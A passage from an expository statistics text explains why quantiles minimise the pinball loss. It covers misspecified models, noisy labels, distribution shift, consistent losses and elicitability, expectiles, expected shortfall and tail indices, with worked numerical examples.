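The same subtraction does not solve the problem for squared error. Subtracting (y − r)² from (y − t)² leaves t² − r² − 2y(t − r), which still grows with y, so its expectation exists only if the mean does. This is expected, because squared error is meant to recover the mean, and here there is no finite mean to recover.

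The bound also matters when comparing two forecasters on heavy-tailed data. A single very large outcome can dominate each forecaster's average pinball loss, but it changes the difference between their losses by only a limited amount. It therefore makes sense to compare the forecasters using the difference in their losses on each outcome.

### Forecasts that depend on predictors

So far the forecast has been one number. With predictors it is a function g, and the forecaster wants the lowest value of E[ρ(Y − g(X))], averaged over both outcomes and predictors. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, give a short argument that reduces this to the problem already solved. Average over outcomes first, holding the predictors at x, and then average over x:

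E[ρ(Y − g(X))] = E[ E[ρ(Y − g(X)) | X] ].

At a given x, g(x) is a number, and the inner average is its expected loss when outcomes follow the conditional distribution F(· | x). The conditional quantile q(x) minimises this expected loss. A function that minimises it at every x also minimises the overall average.

The argument requires that the forecaster can change the forecast at one x without changing it anywhere else. So g can be any measurable function, a class that includes any function a person could write down. If g had to be a straight line, for example, improving the forecast at one x could make it worse at another.

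The excess loss of g is the average over x of the excess losses at each x:

E[ ∫ from q(X) to g(X) of (F(s | X) − τ) ds ].

Each inner integral is zero or more, so the average is zero only if g(x) is a conditional quantile at every x, apart from a set of x values with probability zero. Errors at different x can't cancel, as errors in coverage can. Recall the two groups of equal size, with outcomes 1 to 10 in group A and 11 to 20 in group B, and the three forecasters whose 0.9 quantiles all had overall coverage of 0.9:

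| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Expected loss in A | Expected loss in B | Expected loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 18 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Only the forecaster who uses the conditional quantiles reaches the minimum expected loss of 0.45. The forecaster who always says 18 has twice that loss, although 18 is a correct 0.9 quantile for the two groups combined and no forecast made without knowing the group does better. Knowing the group therefore lowers the minimum expected loss by 0.45. Nakamura and Shiraishi define the importance of a predictor in the same way, as the increase in the lowest achievable expected loss when forecasts can no longer use it. This importance can't be negative, because a forecaster who has the predictor can ignore it.

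The proof needs more care when the outcome has an infinite mean. Steinwart and Christmann assume that outcomes lie in a bounded range. Leroux and colleagues instead require the conditional quantile q to have finite E|q(X)|, and compare it only with functions g for which E|g(X)| is finite. The recentred loss at x is at most max(τ, 1 − τ) × |g(x)| in size, so these conditions keep its overall average finite. The condition on q(X) seems mild, since an outcome can have an infinite mean at every x while its conditional quantiles stay within a narrow range. It is needed because the recentred loss uses 0 as the reference. If q(x) is the reference instead, the expected loss at each x is zero or more, so its average over x is always well defined, though it may be infinite.

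### How the loss grows near the quantile

The integral formula also gives the cost of a small error. Suppose Y has a continuous density near q, with f(q) above zero. For s close to q, F(s) − τ is roughly f(q)(s − q), since the density is the rate at which F rises. Integrating from q to t gives

excess loss ≈ f(q)(t − q)²/2.

So averaging over outcomes smooths the sharp corner in the loss for a single outcome into a curve that looks like a parabola near its lowest point. Nakamura and Shiraishi show that if the density changes by at most L per unit, the error of this approximation is at most L|t − q|³/6. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 10, the density is constant at 0.1, so the approximation is exact. A forecast of 4 instead of 9 then has an excess loss of 0.1 × (9 − 4)²/2 = 1.25.

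For a standard normal outcome at τ = 0.9, the density at the quantile is about 0.175, so the formula gives an excess loss of 0.022 for an error of 0.5 in either direction. The exact excess loss is 0.018 when the forecast is too high and 0.027 when it is too low, because the density is lower above the quantile than below it.

When the density near the quantile is small, the expected loss curve is very flat around its minimum. Suppose 89% of outcomes lie between 0 and 10, 2% between 10 and 30, and 9% between 30 and 40, spread evenly within each range. The 0.9 quantile is 20, where the density is only 0.001. The expected loss is 2.60 at 20 and 2.65 at both 10 and 30, so a forecast that is off by 10 in either direction increases the expected loss by less than 2%.

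That error hardly matters to a seller whose costs are proportional to the pinball loss, because stocking 10 or 30 costs almost the same as stocking 20. But it matters to an engineer who needs the quantile itself, perhaps to set the height of a flood wall, because 10 and 30 are very different answers with almost the same expected loss.

Measured in coverage, the effect of the density reverses. Near the quantile, the coverage error F(t) − τ is about f(q)(t − q), so the excess loss is also about

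(F(t) − τ)²/(2f(q)).

In the example, the forecasts 10 and 30 have coverages of 0.89 and 0.91. A coverage error of 0.01 gives an excess loss of 0.05 there, but only 0.0005 where the density is 0.1. Where outcomes are sparse, as they typically are in the far tail, a forecast error of a given size adds less loss, but a coverage error of a given size adds more because it corresponds to a larger forecast error.

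The excess loss is not always quadratic in the error. Its growth depends on how much probability lies close to the quantile, which Steinwart and Christmann use to classify distributions. If F jumps past τ at the quantile, the excess loss grows in proportion to the error, as it does around 9 in the 1-to-10 example at τ = 0.85. If the density near the quantile stays above some positive number, the excess loss grows at least as fast as the square of the error. If the density falls to zero at the quantile, growth can be slower. For example, a density proportional to the distance from the quantile gives an excess loss that grows with the cube of the error, so very small errors add almost no loss.

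They use this classification to show when a low excess loss implies an accurate forecast. In general, they warn, an expected loss close to the minimum guarantees closeness to the quantile only in a very weak sense. If the density is bounded away from zero, however, the error is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss. For an outcome uniform between −1 and 1 and a forecast of its median, their inequality limits the error to √8 ≈ 2.8 times that square root, while the actual error is exactly 2 times it. The constant grows as the density near the quantile shrinks, so we cannot tell from a small excess loss how far the forecast is from the quantile without knowing something about that density.

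## When the minimiser is not the quantile that was wanted

The proof assumes that the forecaster can choose any forecast at each x, and that the expected loss averages over the outcomes to be forecast. If the model is too simple, or the expected loss averages over the wrong outcomes, a minimiser usually still exists, but it may not be the wanted quantile. The examples below assume unlimited data, so a larger sample would not remove these errors.

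### Models that can't represent the quantile

Suppose half of all cases have outcomes uniform between 0 and 1, and the other half have outcomes uniform between 0 and 10. The 0.9 quantiles of the two groups are 0.9 and 9. Now suppose the forecaster must give every case the same number t. If t is between 1 and 10, it covers all of the narrow group and a fraction t/10 of the wide group, so overall coverage is 0.5 + 0.05t. This equals 0.9 at t = 8, so 8 is the best single forecast. It covers 100% of the narrow group and 80% of the wide one.

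The expected loss of this forecast is 0.625, compared with 0.2475 for the pair of conditional quantiles. The midpoint between 0.9 and 9 would have a higher expected loss, about 0.86. A single forecast ends up close to the wide group's quantile because raising the forecast by one unit above 1 adds only 0.1 to the narrow group's loss, while a forecast well below 9 leaves many of the wide group's outcomes above it.

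The forecast of 8, like the forecast of 18 for the earlier pair of groups, is wrong only if the forecaster knows which group applies and the model can't use that information.

Most models fall between a single number and the complete freedom that the proof needs. Take a straight line, a + bx. Raising a raises the forecast equally at every x, so the slope of the expected loss in a is the slope from the proof, averaged over x:

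E[F(a + bX | X)] − τ,

which is the overall coverage minus the level. If the conditional distributions have no jumps, this slope is zero at the minimum. The best line therefore has the right average coverage even when the true quantile function isn't a line. Koenker recalls that the sample version of this property was the starting point of the work with Bassett.

The same argument for b gives a second condition:

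E[X(F(a + bX | X) − τ)] = 0.

The two conditions make the coverage errors uncorrelated with x, so the errors can't rise steadily with x, but they can be positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Suppose x is 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and outcomes are uniform between 0 and 10 when x is 1 or 3, and between 1.5 and 11.5 when x is 2. The true 0.9 quantiles are 9, 10.5 and 9. The best line is flat at 9.5. It covers 95%, 80% and 95% of outcomes at the three values of x, an average of 90%.

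The guarantee no longer holds without a constant. For example, x could be 1 or 2 with equal probability, with outcomes uniform between 0 and 10 in both cases and the forecast of the 90% quantile restricted to the form bx. Only the second condition applies, and the best b is 7. The forecasts are then 7 and 14, which cover 70% and 100% of outcomes, so average coverage is 85% instead of 90%. Adding a constant would fix this, because the true quantile is 9 at both values of x.

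The argument works for any model that can add the same amount to all its forecasts, including a neural network with a constant in its last layer, as long as training reaches the minimum. Similarly, if a model can shift its forecasts for one group without changing the others, its coverage in that group is correct at the minimum.

### How the best line approximates the quantile

Average coverage says little about how close the line is to the true quantile function. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, answered that question, because economists usually care about the quantiles themselves and not about forecasting under unequal penalties. Their result follows from the integral formula for excess loss. If the outcome has a density at a given x, then F(q) = τ, so the integrand F(s) − τ equals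 F(s) − F(q). Writing this difference as an integral of the density and swapping the order of integration gives

excess loss = w × (t − q)², where w = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − u) f(q + u(t − q)) du.

The line that minimises expected pinball loss also minimises a weighted average of the squared distance to the true quantile function. The weight at each x depends on the density of the outcome between the true quantile and the line, and density nearer the true quantile counts more. Least squares has a similar property for the mean, but it weights each x only by how often it occurs.

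When the line is close to the quantile, w is roughly f(q)/2, so quantile regression fits best where outcomes are dense around the quantile. This approximation can be far off when the errors are large. In the two-group example, the densities at the quantiles are 1 and 0.1, so the approximation would give the narrow group ten times the weight of the wide one and put the best single forecast at about 1.6. At the forecast of 8, the actual weights are 0.014 for the narrow group and 0.05 for the wide one. The narrow group's weight is so low because most of the gap between 0.9 and 8 contains none of its outcomes.

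Angrist and colleagues also prove a second version of the result. If each weight is fixed at half the plain average of the density between the quantile and the best line, weighted least squares returns the same line. Here the fixed weights are about 0.007 and 0.05, and the weighted average of 0.9 and 9 is 8, as expected.

They then tested the approximation on US census data for men aged 40 to 49, with between 65,000 and 97,000 men in each census. They measured inequality as the gap between the 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles of log weekly wages among men with the same schooling, experience and race. Without assuming a linear model, they found that the gap averaged 1.2 in 1980, about 1.35 in 1990 and about 1.43 in 2000. Linear quantile regression matched these averages almost exactly, but it fitted less well within particular schooling groups, so the good overall fit is little reassurance about its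 estimates for a single group, such as college graduates.

### Labels that are not outcomes

Some datasets record several outcomes for each case, such as the price of a holiday flat in different months. If we train a model on the 0.9 sample quantile of each case's M outcomes, using the pinball loss at τ = 0.9, the minimiser is generally too high. The sample quantile varies from one set of M draws to the next, roughly centred on the true quantile, and the pinball loss recovers the 0.9 quantile of these varying estimates.

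Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, work out the size of the error. When M is large, the sample quantile is approximately normal around q, with standard deviation √(τ(1 − τ)/M)/f(q). The τ-quantile of a normal variable lies Φ⁻¹(τ) standard deviations above its mean, where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the standard normal quantile. So

bias ≈ Φ⁻¹(τ) × √(τ(1 − τ)/M) / f(q).

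For a standard normal outcome with τ = 0.9 and M = 20, √(τ(1 − τ)/M) is 0.067 and f(q) is 0.175, so the standard deviation is 0.067/0.175 = 0.38. Multiplying by 1.28 gives a bias of 0.49, which moves the target from about 1.28 to about 1.77. About 96% of outcomes fall below 1.77, rather than the intended 90%.

The formula is an approximation, and 20 draws is a small sample. The exact distribution of the sample quantile gives a target of about 1.6, with coverage of about 94.5%. The formula fails with a single draw. The sample quantile is then the outcome itself, so there is no bias, but the formula gives 2.19.

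The bias is zero at the median and negative below it, so an interval between a low and a high quantile is too wide. Halving the bias takes four times as many draws per case.

Zhu and colleagues recommend treating each sample quantile as a noisy measurement of the true one and training with absolute or squared error instead. The minimiser is then the median or mean of the sample quantile. Both converge to q as M grows, but neither is exact for small M. In the example with 20 draws, both are about 1.15, which covers about 87% of outcomes, so the error is smaller than before and in the opposite direction. Applying the pinball loss to the raw outcomes avoids the problem for any M, but Zhu and colleagues did not include this among the four options they compared.

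For that comparison, they trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters to predict 99 quantiles of a rental listing's price from its description. The last column is a skill score based on pinball losses at all levels, and higher is better:

| Loss and label | Average error in the quantiles | Width of 95% interval, relative to median | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, sample quantiles | 26.6% | 3.6% | 0.468 |
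| Squared error, sample quantiles | 26.6% | 4.2% | 0.474 |
| Pinball, sample quantiles | 32.7% | 151% | 0.533 |
| Pinball, sample median at every level | 32.8% | 152% | 0.533 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that absolute error is the best choice. They attribute the pinball models' higher skill scores to training on nearly the same criterion that the score uses, and they consider the intervals too wide to use.

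Their theory doesn't explain the last row. Sample medians vary less than outcomes do, so training on them should give intervals that are too narrow, but these intervals were the widest. This is probably because the theory treats a listing's prices as independent draws given its description. A flat's price probably changes little from month to month, while two flats with similar descriptions can have very different prices. The pinball loss then recovers the spread of prices across similar flats, and absolute error recovers the typical spread for one flat.

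If so, the wide interval may be the better prediction of what an unfamiliar flat will cost. Coverage would help settle this, but their metrics don't include it.

### Noisy outcomes

Random errors in recording the outcome also move the minimiser. People often misreport their income in surveys, for example. If the errors average zero and are independent of everything else, they don't bias the slopes of a least-squares regression, but *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models* (Hausman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that they do bias quantile regression.

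Suppose the true outcome is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The recorded outcome adds normal noise with standard deviation 1:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 0.9 quantile | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 quantile of recorded outcomes | 1.81 | 2.87 | 1.05 |
| Coverage of true outcomes by the recorded quantile | 96.5% | 92.4% | |

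The noise inflates both groups' quantiles, but the smaller one more, so the difference between them shrinks. The difference in means is still zero.

Hausman and colleagues correct for this by modelling the error as well as the quantiles. *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (Su, 2026) extends their approach to predictors that people partly choose, such as a household's total spending. These predictors cause a separate problem, even with perfect records. Minimising the pinball loss recovers the quantile among households that spend a given amount, which can differ from the quantile that would result if we set every household's spending to that amount. Su's method requires measurement error that is independent of the true outcome and the predictors, and another variable that shifts the chosen predictor without directly affecting the outcome.

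Noise also distorts comparisons between finished forecasts. In group A, a forecast of 1.81 would have a lower expected loss on the recorded outcomes than the correct 1.28. By the integral formula, the difference in expected loss between two forecasts depends only on the values of F between them, so a noisy stand-in for the outcome gives the right difference if its distribution function matches F over that range. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) proves that the stand-in gives the right difference for every pair of forecasts only if it has the same distribution as the outcome. For comparing forecasts of the mean, it only has to be unbiased.

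### Training on one population and forecasting another

If a forecaster trains on one population and uses the forecast q on another, with distribution function G, the coverage is G(q), which can be any value from 0 to 1. Suppose demand was uniform between 0 and 10 in the training data and is now uniform between 2 and 12. The old 0.9 quantile, 9, now covers 70% of outcomes, so a shop that stocks 9 units runs out on three days in ten instead of the planned one. The old 0.99 quantile, 9.9, covers 79%, so a shop that stocks that amount runs out on 21% of days instead of the planned 1%.

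The damage depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but outcomes at each x follow the same distribution as before. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* that the conditional quantiles then stay the same. A model that has learned the true conditional quantile function therefore keeps its coverage at every x.

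A misspecified model doesn't have this protection. Return to the groups with outcomes between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 10, where the best single forecast was 8 for an even mix:

| Share in the wide group | Coverage of the forecast 8 | Best single forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 90% | 8 |
| 90% | 82% | 8.89 |

The conditional forecasts 0.9 and 9 would cover 90% in every row.

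If the forecaster knows the new mix, reweighting the training data gives the right minimiser. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) states the general rule. Multiply each case's loss by w(x), the frequency of x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one, and minimise the average over the old population. For a population with 90% in the wide group, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for that group and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the narrow one. The weighted coverage errors must then cancel:

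0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.5 × 1.8 × (t/10 − 0.9) = 0,

which gives t = 8.89, as in the table.

Reweighting requires every x in the new population to occur in the old one, since weights cannot replace missing cases. It also doesn't correct for a change in the distribution of outcomes at a given x, as in the demand example. In that case the forecaster needs outcomes from the new population, and could use them to correct the forecasts as they arrive.

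### Changing the scale of the outcome

Analysts often take the logarithm of a skewed outcome before fitting a model, which is harmless for quantiles in principle. If g is strictly increasing, Y ≤ q exactly when g(Y) ≤ g(q), so the two events have the same probability. If q is the 0.9 quantile of income, then log q is the 0.9 quantile of log income, and exponentiating log q gives q again.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, note that a decreasing transformation changes the quantile level from τ to 1 − τ. For example, if the 0.9 quantile of travel time on a 60-kilometre trip is 1.5 hours, the 0.1 quantile of speed is 40 kilometres per hour.

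Koenker uses the rule for increasing transformations to explain how quantile regression can cope with censored data, where values beyond a limit are recorded as the limit. Suppose demand is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and a shop always stocks 8. Its sales are the smaller of demand and 8. The 0.65 quantile is 7 for both sales and demand, so the shop can learn it from its sales records. The 0.9 quantile of sales is 8, so the shop learns only that the 0.9 quantile of demand is at least 8. Mean sales are 5.2 and mean demand is 5.5, but the shop can't work out the difference from its sales records alone.

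Means don't survive a change of scale. Tyralis and Papacharalampous study an outcome whose logarithm is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a forecaster minimises the squared error between the a-th powers of the forecast and the outcome, the minimiser is exp(μ + aσ²/2). With μ = 0 and σ = 1.2, their formula gives the squared-error results for the powers in this table:

| Scale of the loss | Minimiser under squared error | Minimiser under pinball loss at τ = 0.9 |
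|---|---|---|
| log y | 1.00 | 4.65 |
| √y | 1.43 | 4.65 |
| y | 2.05 | 4.65 |
| y² | 4.22 | 4.65 |

A simple formula for predicting Melbourne house prices from building area was fitted three times, using squared error on the square root of price, on price and on price squared. On held-out houses, each formula had the lowest loss on the scale used to train it. No formula was best overall, because each estimated a different quantity. The pinball loss doesn't have this problem if the model can represent the quantile.

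If the model is misspecified, though, the scale matters for quantiles too. Recall the model without a constant, where the forecast is bx, x is 1 or 2, and outcomes are always uniform between 0 and 10. The best b was 7. On the logarithmic scale the forecast is log b + log x, which does have a constant, so average coverage has to be 90%. The best b is now 8, giving forecasts of 8 and 16 with coverage of 80% and 100%:

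| b | Excess loss on the original scale | Excess loss on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.325 | 0.0325 |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.0291 |

Each value of b does better on one scale, although both losses have the true quantile as their minimiser. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) reports Patton's result that two losses that target the same feature can disagree about which of two forecasters is better if a forecast comes from a misspecified model or contains estimation error, or if neither forecaster's information includes the other's.

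Zhu and colleagues trained on log prices and converted the predictions back to prices before scoring them. The conversion preserves quantiles, but if the model fits imperfectly, the best fit on the log scale is generally not the best fit in dollars. A forecaster whose costs are proportional to the error in dollars should therefore use the average loss in dollars both to train models and to choose between them.

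## Honest reporting and the other losses that recover quantiles

The proof that a quantile minimises the expected pinball loss works for any distribution, including one that describes a forecaster's beliefs. Suppose an analyst pays a forecaster a fixed fee minus the pinball loss at τ = 0.9, and the forecaster believes that demand is uniform between 0 and 10. The forecaster then expects to earn most by reporting 9, the 0.9 quantile of those beliefs.

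A second forecaster, who believes that demand is uniform between 0 and 20, does best to report 18. At least one of the two is wrong about demand, but both have the same reason to be honest. If the first is right, the second loses 1.3 per outcome on average and the first loses 0.45, so over time the payments also favour the better-informed forecaster.

### Consistent losses and elicitable features

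A loss is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or its 0.9 quantile, if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected loss for every distribution under consideration. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected loss. When a quantile is an interval, any number in it counts as a correct report. A feature is elicitable if at least one loss is strictly consistent for it.

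Strict consistency depends on the set of distributions considered. The pinball loss is strictly consistent for a quantile among distributions with a finite mean, and squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with a finite variance.

Murphy and Daan used the word "consistent" in this sense in 1985, in a chapter on evaluating forecasts in the atmospheric sciences. Fisher's criterion of consistency is a different idea. The same year, Kent Osband developed the general theory in a doctoral thesis on incentives for better cost forecasts. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting then brought the theory together and argued that people often ignore it when evaluating forecasts in practice.

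### A simulation in which knowledge loses

Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of the volatile asset price mentioned in the first section. Each day's price is the square of a normal variable with mean zero, whose variance σ² changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows the process and reports the true mean, σ². An "optimist" always reports 5, and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. The last row gives a fourth forecaster, who also knows the process but reports whatever minimises the expected value of the score in each column:

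| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best report for each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

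The pessimist, who knows nothing about the process, beats the statistician on absolute error because the price is very skewed, so its mean is above the actual price on about 68% of days. Absolute error is consistent for the median, which is 0.455σ². If the statistician reports the median instead of the mean, the score falls to 0.86 and knowing the process is an advantage again.

Percentage error tends to favour forecasts that are too low. It divides each error by the actual price, and the prices here are often close to zero, so the result is enormous unless the forecast is close to zero as well. The fourth forecaster reports 0.0000000001 every day and has by far the lowest average error. In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

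Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or naming the feature wanted and using a loss that is consistent for it. Asking for "a forecast" and choosing a score afterwards does neither, and the same is true of using several scores that are consistent for different features. For example, the US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by both squared error and percentage error, but no single set of estimates can be expected to minimise both.

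### Every loss that recovers a quantile

The pinball loss is not the only loss that is consistent for a quantile. Gneiting summarises results of Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), which show that the others all have the form

L(t, y) = (1{t ≥ y} − τ)(g(t) − g(y)),

where g is a function that never decreases. The result assumes that the loss is zero for a perfect forecast and never negative, that it changes continuously with t, and that it has a continuous slope in t except at t = y. Choosing g(t) = t gives the pinball loss, and choosing g(t) = log t gives the pinball loss on the logarithmic scale.

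These losses work for the same reason as the pinball loss. If g has a derivative g′, the expected loss at t has slope

(F(t) − τ) g′(t).

Since g′ is never negative, it can change how steep the slope is but not its sign, so the expected loss still decreases up to the quantile and increases after it. If g is strictly increasing and the average of g(Y) is finite, the loss is strictly consistent.

To see why no other form works, take an outcome that equals a with probability τ and b with probability 1 − τ, where a is less than b. Every t between a and b is then a τ-quantile, so a consistent loss must have the same expected value at all of them. Its slope there is zero:

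τ × (slope of L(t, a)) + (1 − τ) × (slope of L(t, b)) = 0.

Hence the slope for the low outcome divided by 1 − τ equals the slope for the high outcome divided by −τ. The left-hand side doesn't contain b and the right-hand side doesn't contain a, so their common value, h(t), depends on neither. The slope of the loss is therefore (1 − τ)h(t) when the outcome is below the forecast and −τh(t) when it is above. Integrating this slope from y to t gives the formula, where g is the integral of h. The function g can't decrease, because some forecast would then have a negative loss.

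This technique is called Osband's principle, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe how to use it in reverse to construct a loss. The construction starts with an expression whose average is zero only when t equals the wanted feature, such as 1{t ≥ y} − τ for a quantile. Multiplying it by any positive function of t and integrating with respect to t gives a strictly consistent loss, after reversing the sign if necessary.

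The freedom to choose g is useful for outcomes with an infinite mean. The outcome that exceeds any number y above 1 with probability 1/y has an infinite expected pinball loss, but its expected loss with g(t) = −1/t is finite. That loss is smallest at the true 0.9 quantile, 10, where it is 0.0450, compared with 0.0500 for a forecast of 5 and 0.0463 for a forecast of 20. A bounded g like this one makes the quantile elicitable for every distribution without recentring.

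Fissler and Ziegel (2015) show in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that, under similar conditions, the only strictly consistent losses for several quantiles are sums of such single-quantile losses, one for each level. This is why combined scores take that form.

### When two consistent losses disagree

As the previous section showed, losses that share the true quantile as their minimiser can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 10, so the 0.9 quantile is 9, and two forecasters report 7.4 and 11:

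| Forecast | Excess loss, g(t) = t | Excess loss, g(t) = log t |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.128 | 0.0162 |
| 11 | 0.150 | 0.0147 |

The pinball loss favours 7.4 and the logarithmic version favours 11.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain the disagreement by breaking every consistent loss into simple pieces, one for each threshold θ. The piece for θ is

- τ when t ≤ θ < y
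- 1 − τ when y ≤ θ < t
- 0 otherwise.

Each piece describes a bet. At τ = 0.9, for example, the bet wins $9 if the outcome exceeds θ and loses $1 if it doesn't. Betting is worthwhile when the chance of exceeding θ is more than 10%, that is, when the 0.9 quantile is above θ. Someone who bets only when the forecast t is above θ misses a $9 win if t is not above θ but the outcome is, and loses $1 if t is above θ but the outcome is not. These two losses are in the ratio τ to 1 − τ.

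The pinball loss adds up the pieces over all thresholds with equal weight. At τ = 0.9, an outcome 5 above the forecast has a loss of 0.9 at every threshold between the two, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Any other consistent loss weights the thresholds by g′(θ). In the example, the forecast 7.4 leads to bad bets at thresholds between 7.4 and 9, and the forecast 11 does so between 9 and 11. The logarithmic loss weights each threshold by 1/θ, so it gives less weight to the high forecaster's mistakes.

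This reduces infinitely many comparisons to one curve for each forecaster, showing the average loss at each threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent loss. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the loss weights the thresholds. Ehm and colleagues call the plot a Murphy diagram, and the area under each curve is the forecaster's average pinball loss. With real data, only thresholds that equal a forecast or an outcome need checking, because the curves are flat in between.

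They compared two methods of forecasting the 0.9 quantile of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, over 5,136 hours in 2003. One used weather patterns at several sites, and the other used a simple autoregression, which predicts from recent values. Coverage was similar, at 89.7% for the first method and 90.9% for the second. But the first method's forecasts were lower on average, at 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, and it also did better on the diagram.

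A gap between two curves could still be due to chance. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, built a statistical test of whether a benchmark is at least as good as a competitor at every threshold. They applied it to forecasts of extreme daily losses on the S&P 500 share index. Models that forecast the quantile directly did at least as well as two simple methods under every consistent loss.

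Andrew Patton recommends announcing one specific loss in advance to avoid the problem. Ehm and colleagues agree that anyone who pays forecasters should do this, but point out that a national weather service has many users with different costs, for whom the whole curve is more informative.

### Expectiles

If the errors in the pinball loss are squared, minimising it gives the expectile, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, instead of the quantile. The expectile at level τ is the forecast t that minimises the expected value of a loss equal to τ(y − t)² when the outcome y is above t and (1 − τ)(t − y)² when y is below t. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean.

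A quantile depends on the probability on each side of it, while an expectile also depends on how far away the outcomes are. At the τ expectile, τ times the average amount by which outcomes exceed it equals (1 − τ) times the average amount by which they fall below it, with outcomes on the other side counted as zero in each average. For the numbers 1 to 10, each equally likely, the 0.9 expectile is about 7.97. Only 70% of outcomes fall at or below it, so an expectile's level need not equal its coverage. If the outcome 10 becomes 100, the expectile rises to 52.5, while 9 remains a 0.9 quantile.

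Ehm and colleagues interpret expectiles through an investment decision under tax. Suppose an investor pays a fixed price for an uncertain return, the state taxes half of any profit, and losses earn no tax relief. The investment is worth making if the ⅓ expectile of the return exceeds the price. If the state treated profits and losses alike, the investor would compare the price with the mean return instead.

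### Expected shortfall needs a second number

Banks often measure risk by a high quantile of their losses, called value at risk. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst 1 − τ share of losses, also reflects how bad the losses beyond that quantile are. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) reports that expected shortfall has become the standard measure in banking regulation. However, no loss function is strictly consistent for it.

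The proof uses a condition that goes back to Osband. If one report is the best for each of two populations, it is also the best for any blend of them, because the expected loss for the blend is a weighted average of the two expected losses. An elicitable feature that has the same value in two populations must therefore keep that value in the blend. Gneiting shows that expected shortfall doesn't. Numbers that fit Gneiting's construction, with τ = 0.9, are:

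- Portfolio 1 loses 0 with probability 90%, 10 with probability 5% and 30 with probability 5%.
- Portfolio 2 loses 15 with probability 90% and 20 with probability 10%.

Each has an expected shortfall of 20. In an equal blend, the worst tenth of losses consists of 2.5% at 30, 5% at 20 and 2.5% at 15, which average 21.25.

Fissler and Ziegel showed that, under mild conditions, expected shortfall is elicitable if the forecaster also reports the quantile. Osband had already shown that the variance, which isn't elicitable alone, is elicitable together with the mean. That case is easier because the mean and variance can be converted into the averages of Y and Y². Fissler and Ziegel disproved other researchers' conjecture that such a conversion is always necessary.

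The intuition, as given in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), is that once the quantile is fixed, expected shortfall is just an average. The pinball loss makes the link exact:

expected shortfall = mean + (lowest expected pinball loss)/(1 − τ).

The quantile is the forecast that minimises the expected pinball loss, and expected shortfall depends on the minimum value of that loss. For portfolio 1, the mean is 2 and the minimum expected loss is 1.8, so the expected shortfall is 2 + 10 × 1.8 = 20.

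A loss for the pair follows from this. Let r(t, y) = t + max(y − t, 0)/(1 − τ). Its average is lowest when t is the quantile, and its lowest average is the expected shortfall. If the reported shortfall e is positive, one suitable loss is

log e + r(t, y)/e.

For any e, the expected loss is lowest when t is the quantile. With that t, it equals log e plus the true shortfall divided by e, which is lowest when e is the true shortfall.

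*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out the drawback of this solution, which is that it can only compare pairs of estimates. For portfolio 1, the correct pair, quantile 10 and shortfall 20, has an expected loss of 4.00. The pair 10 and 15 has a lower loss than the pair 15 and 20 (4.04 against 4.12), even though its shortfall is wrong and the other pair's is right. Still, this solution can be used to compare two banks' risk models, which expected shortfall alone cannot, and Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) propose using it that way in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*.

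### The tail index can't be elicited at all

A tail index measures how slowly the probability of extreme values falls off. If an outcome exceeds y with probability y^(−1/γ), then γ is a tail index, and a larger γ means a heavier tail. The probability of an outcome above 1,000 is one in a million at γ = 0.5 and one in a thousand at γ = 1.

In a mixture of the two distributions with only 0.1% weight on the heavier one, the heavier part still contributes about a thousand times as much as the lighter part to the probability of exceeding a million, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises. The mixture's tail index is therefore 1 for any nonzero weight on the heavier one.

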